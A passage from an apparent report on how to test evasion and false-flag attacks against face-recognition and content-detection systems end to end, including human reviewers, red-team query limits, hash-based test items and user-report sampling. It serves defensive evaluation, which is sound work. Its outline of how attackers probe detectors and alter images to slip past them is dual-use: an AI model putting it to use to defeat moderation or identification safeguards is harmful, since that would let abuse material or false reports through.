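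The reviewer's effect also depends on how police search. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator examines a list of 50 candidates, as with Italy's SARI system, and that a tool reduces how often the right person appears at the top from 90% of searches to 20%. A machine-only test that counts only the top result would show the tool defeating the software in 80% of searches. But if the person is still among the 50 in 70% of searches, and the operator picks them out in half of those, police identify them in 35% of all searches, so in this case the reviewer weakens the protection by correcting the software's mistakes.

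A tool that alters faces in photographs can also shift the risk of being identified to someone else. If the altered face looks more like a stranger's, the software may return the stranger, and the operator may accept the match. A good test would therefore give trained operators original and altered photographs, include searches where the right person isn't in the database, and compare how often the operators name the right person, the wrong person or nobody.

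Even a tool that passes this test protects only the pictures it has altered. London's street cameras compare faces mainly with custody photographs, so altering one's own social media pictures would make no difference there. A human operator who can't identify someone by their face can also use their clothes, a tattoo, a friend in the background or the name on the account.

### Testing the whole system

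Reviewers would need 10,000 hours to check all 600,000 of Alecci and colleagues' queries at a minute each. It makes more sense to use the machine-only test to find which alterations get past the detector, then test those few on the whole system, as Yuan and colleagues did with their phishing pages.

On the platform, testers could take about 2,100 targets, alter half of them, and send them all through the normal process over a week. This test would detect a fall in end-to-end recall from 81% to 76% about four times in five. It would add only 300 targets a day to the usual 10,000, so targets would stay almost as rare as before. A laboratory session in which half of the pictures are targets would avoid the low-prevalence effect and probably overstate how well reviewers perform.

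The reviewers should be the people who normally do the work, with their usual queue, screen and time limits. The operator should tell them in advance that it runs such tests, but not when or on which items. If they knew a test was under way, they might review more slowly and carefully, and the test would measure their best effort instead of their usual performance.

Companies can't keep a collection of abuse images for testing, because possessing them is a crime in many countries. An operator can instead put the hash of a harmless picture on its list and follow that picture from the flag to the final action. This tests the matching, the queue and the software that carries out decisions, but not whether reviewers recognise abuse. Police or a clearing house that can lawfully hold the material could test this separately, as the Delft researchers did with the Dutch police.

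The team playing the attacker also needs realistic limits. Testers could run one version in which the attackers learn only whether their accounts survive, and another in which they can query the detector freely. The difference between the two would show how much the platform gains by keeping its detector private. In both versions, the testers should record how many accounts the attackers lost before they succeeded, because an attack that works on the hundredth attempt is much less of a threat if the platform bans the attacker after the third.

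User reports are the hardest part to test, because an operator can't post harmful material to see whether users report it. It can instead check random samples of unflagged items for real targets that the detector missed, and count how many of them users had already reported. The platform's sample of 100,000 unflagged items contained ten missed targets. If users had reported three of these, the estimated reporting rate would be 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. End-to-end recall under the evasion attack could then be anywhere from 44% to 73%. Repeating the sample every month for a year would yield about 120 missed targets, enough to estimate the reporting rate to within about eight percentage points. Users might still report items altered to evade the detector at a different rate.

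For an evasion attack, the main result should be the share of targets that the platform removes within 24 hours and how many people saw each one before its removal. For a false-flag attack, it should be the number of people whom the platform wrongly restricts or reports, how long each restriction lasts, and how much longer other flags wait for review. Testers should not flood the live queue, since that would delay the review of real abuse. They can estimate waiting times with a simulator like Facebook's and give reviewers a small sample of the crafted items to measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm them.
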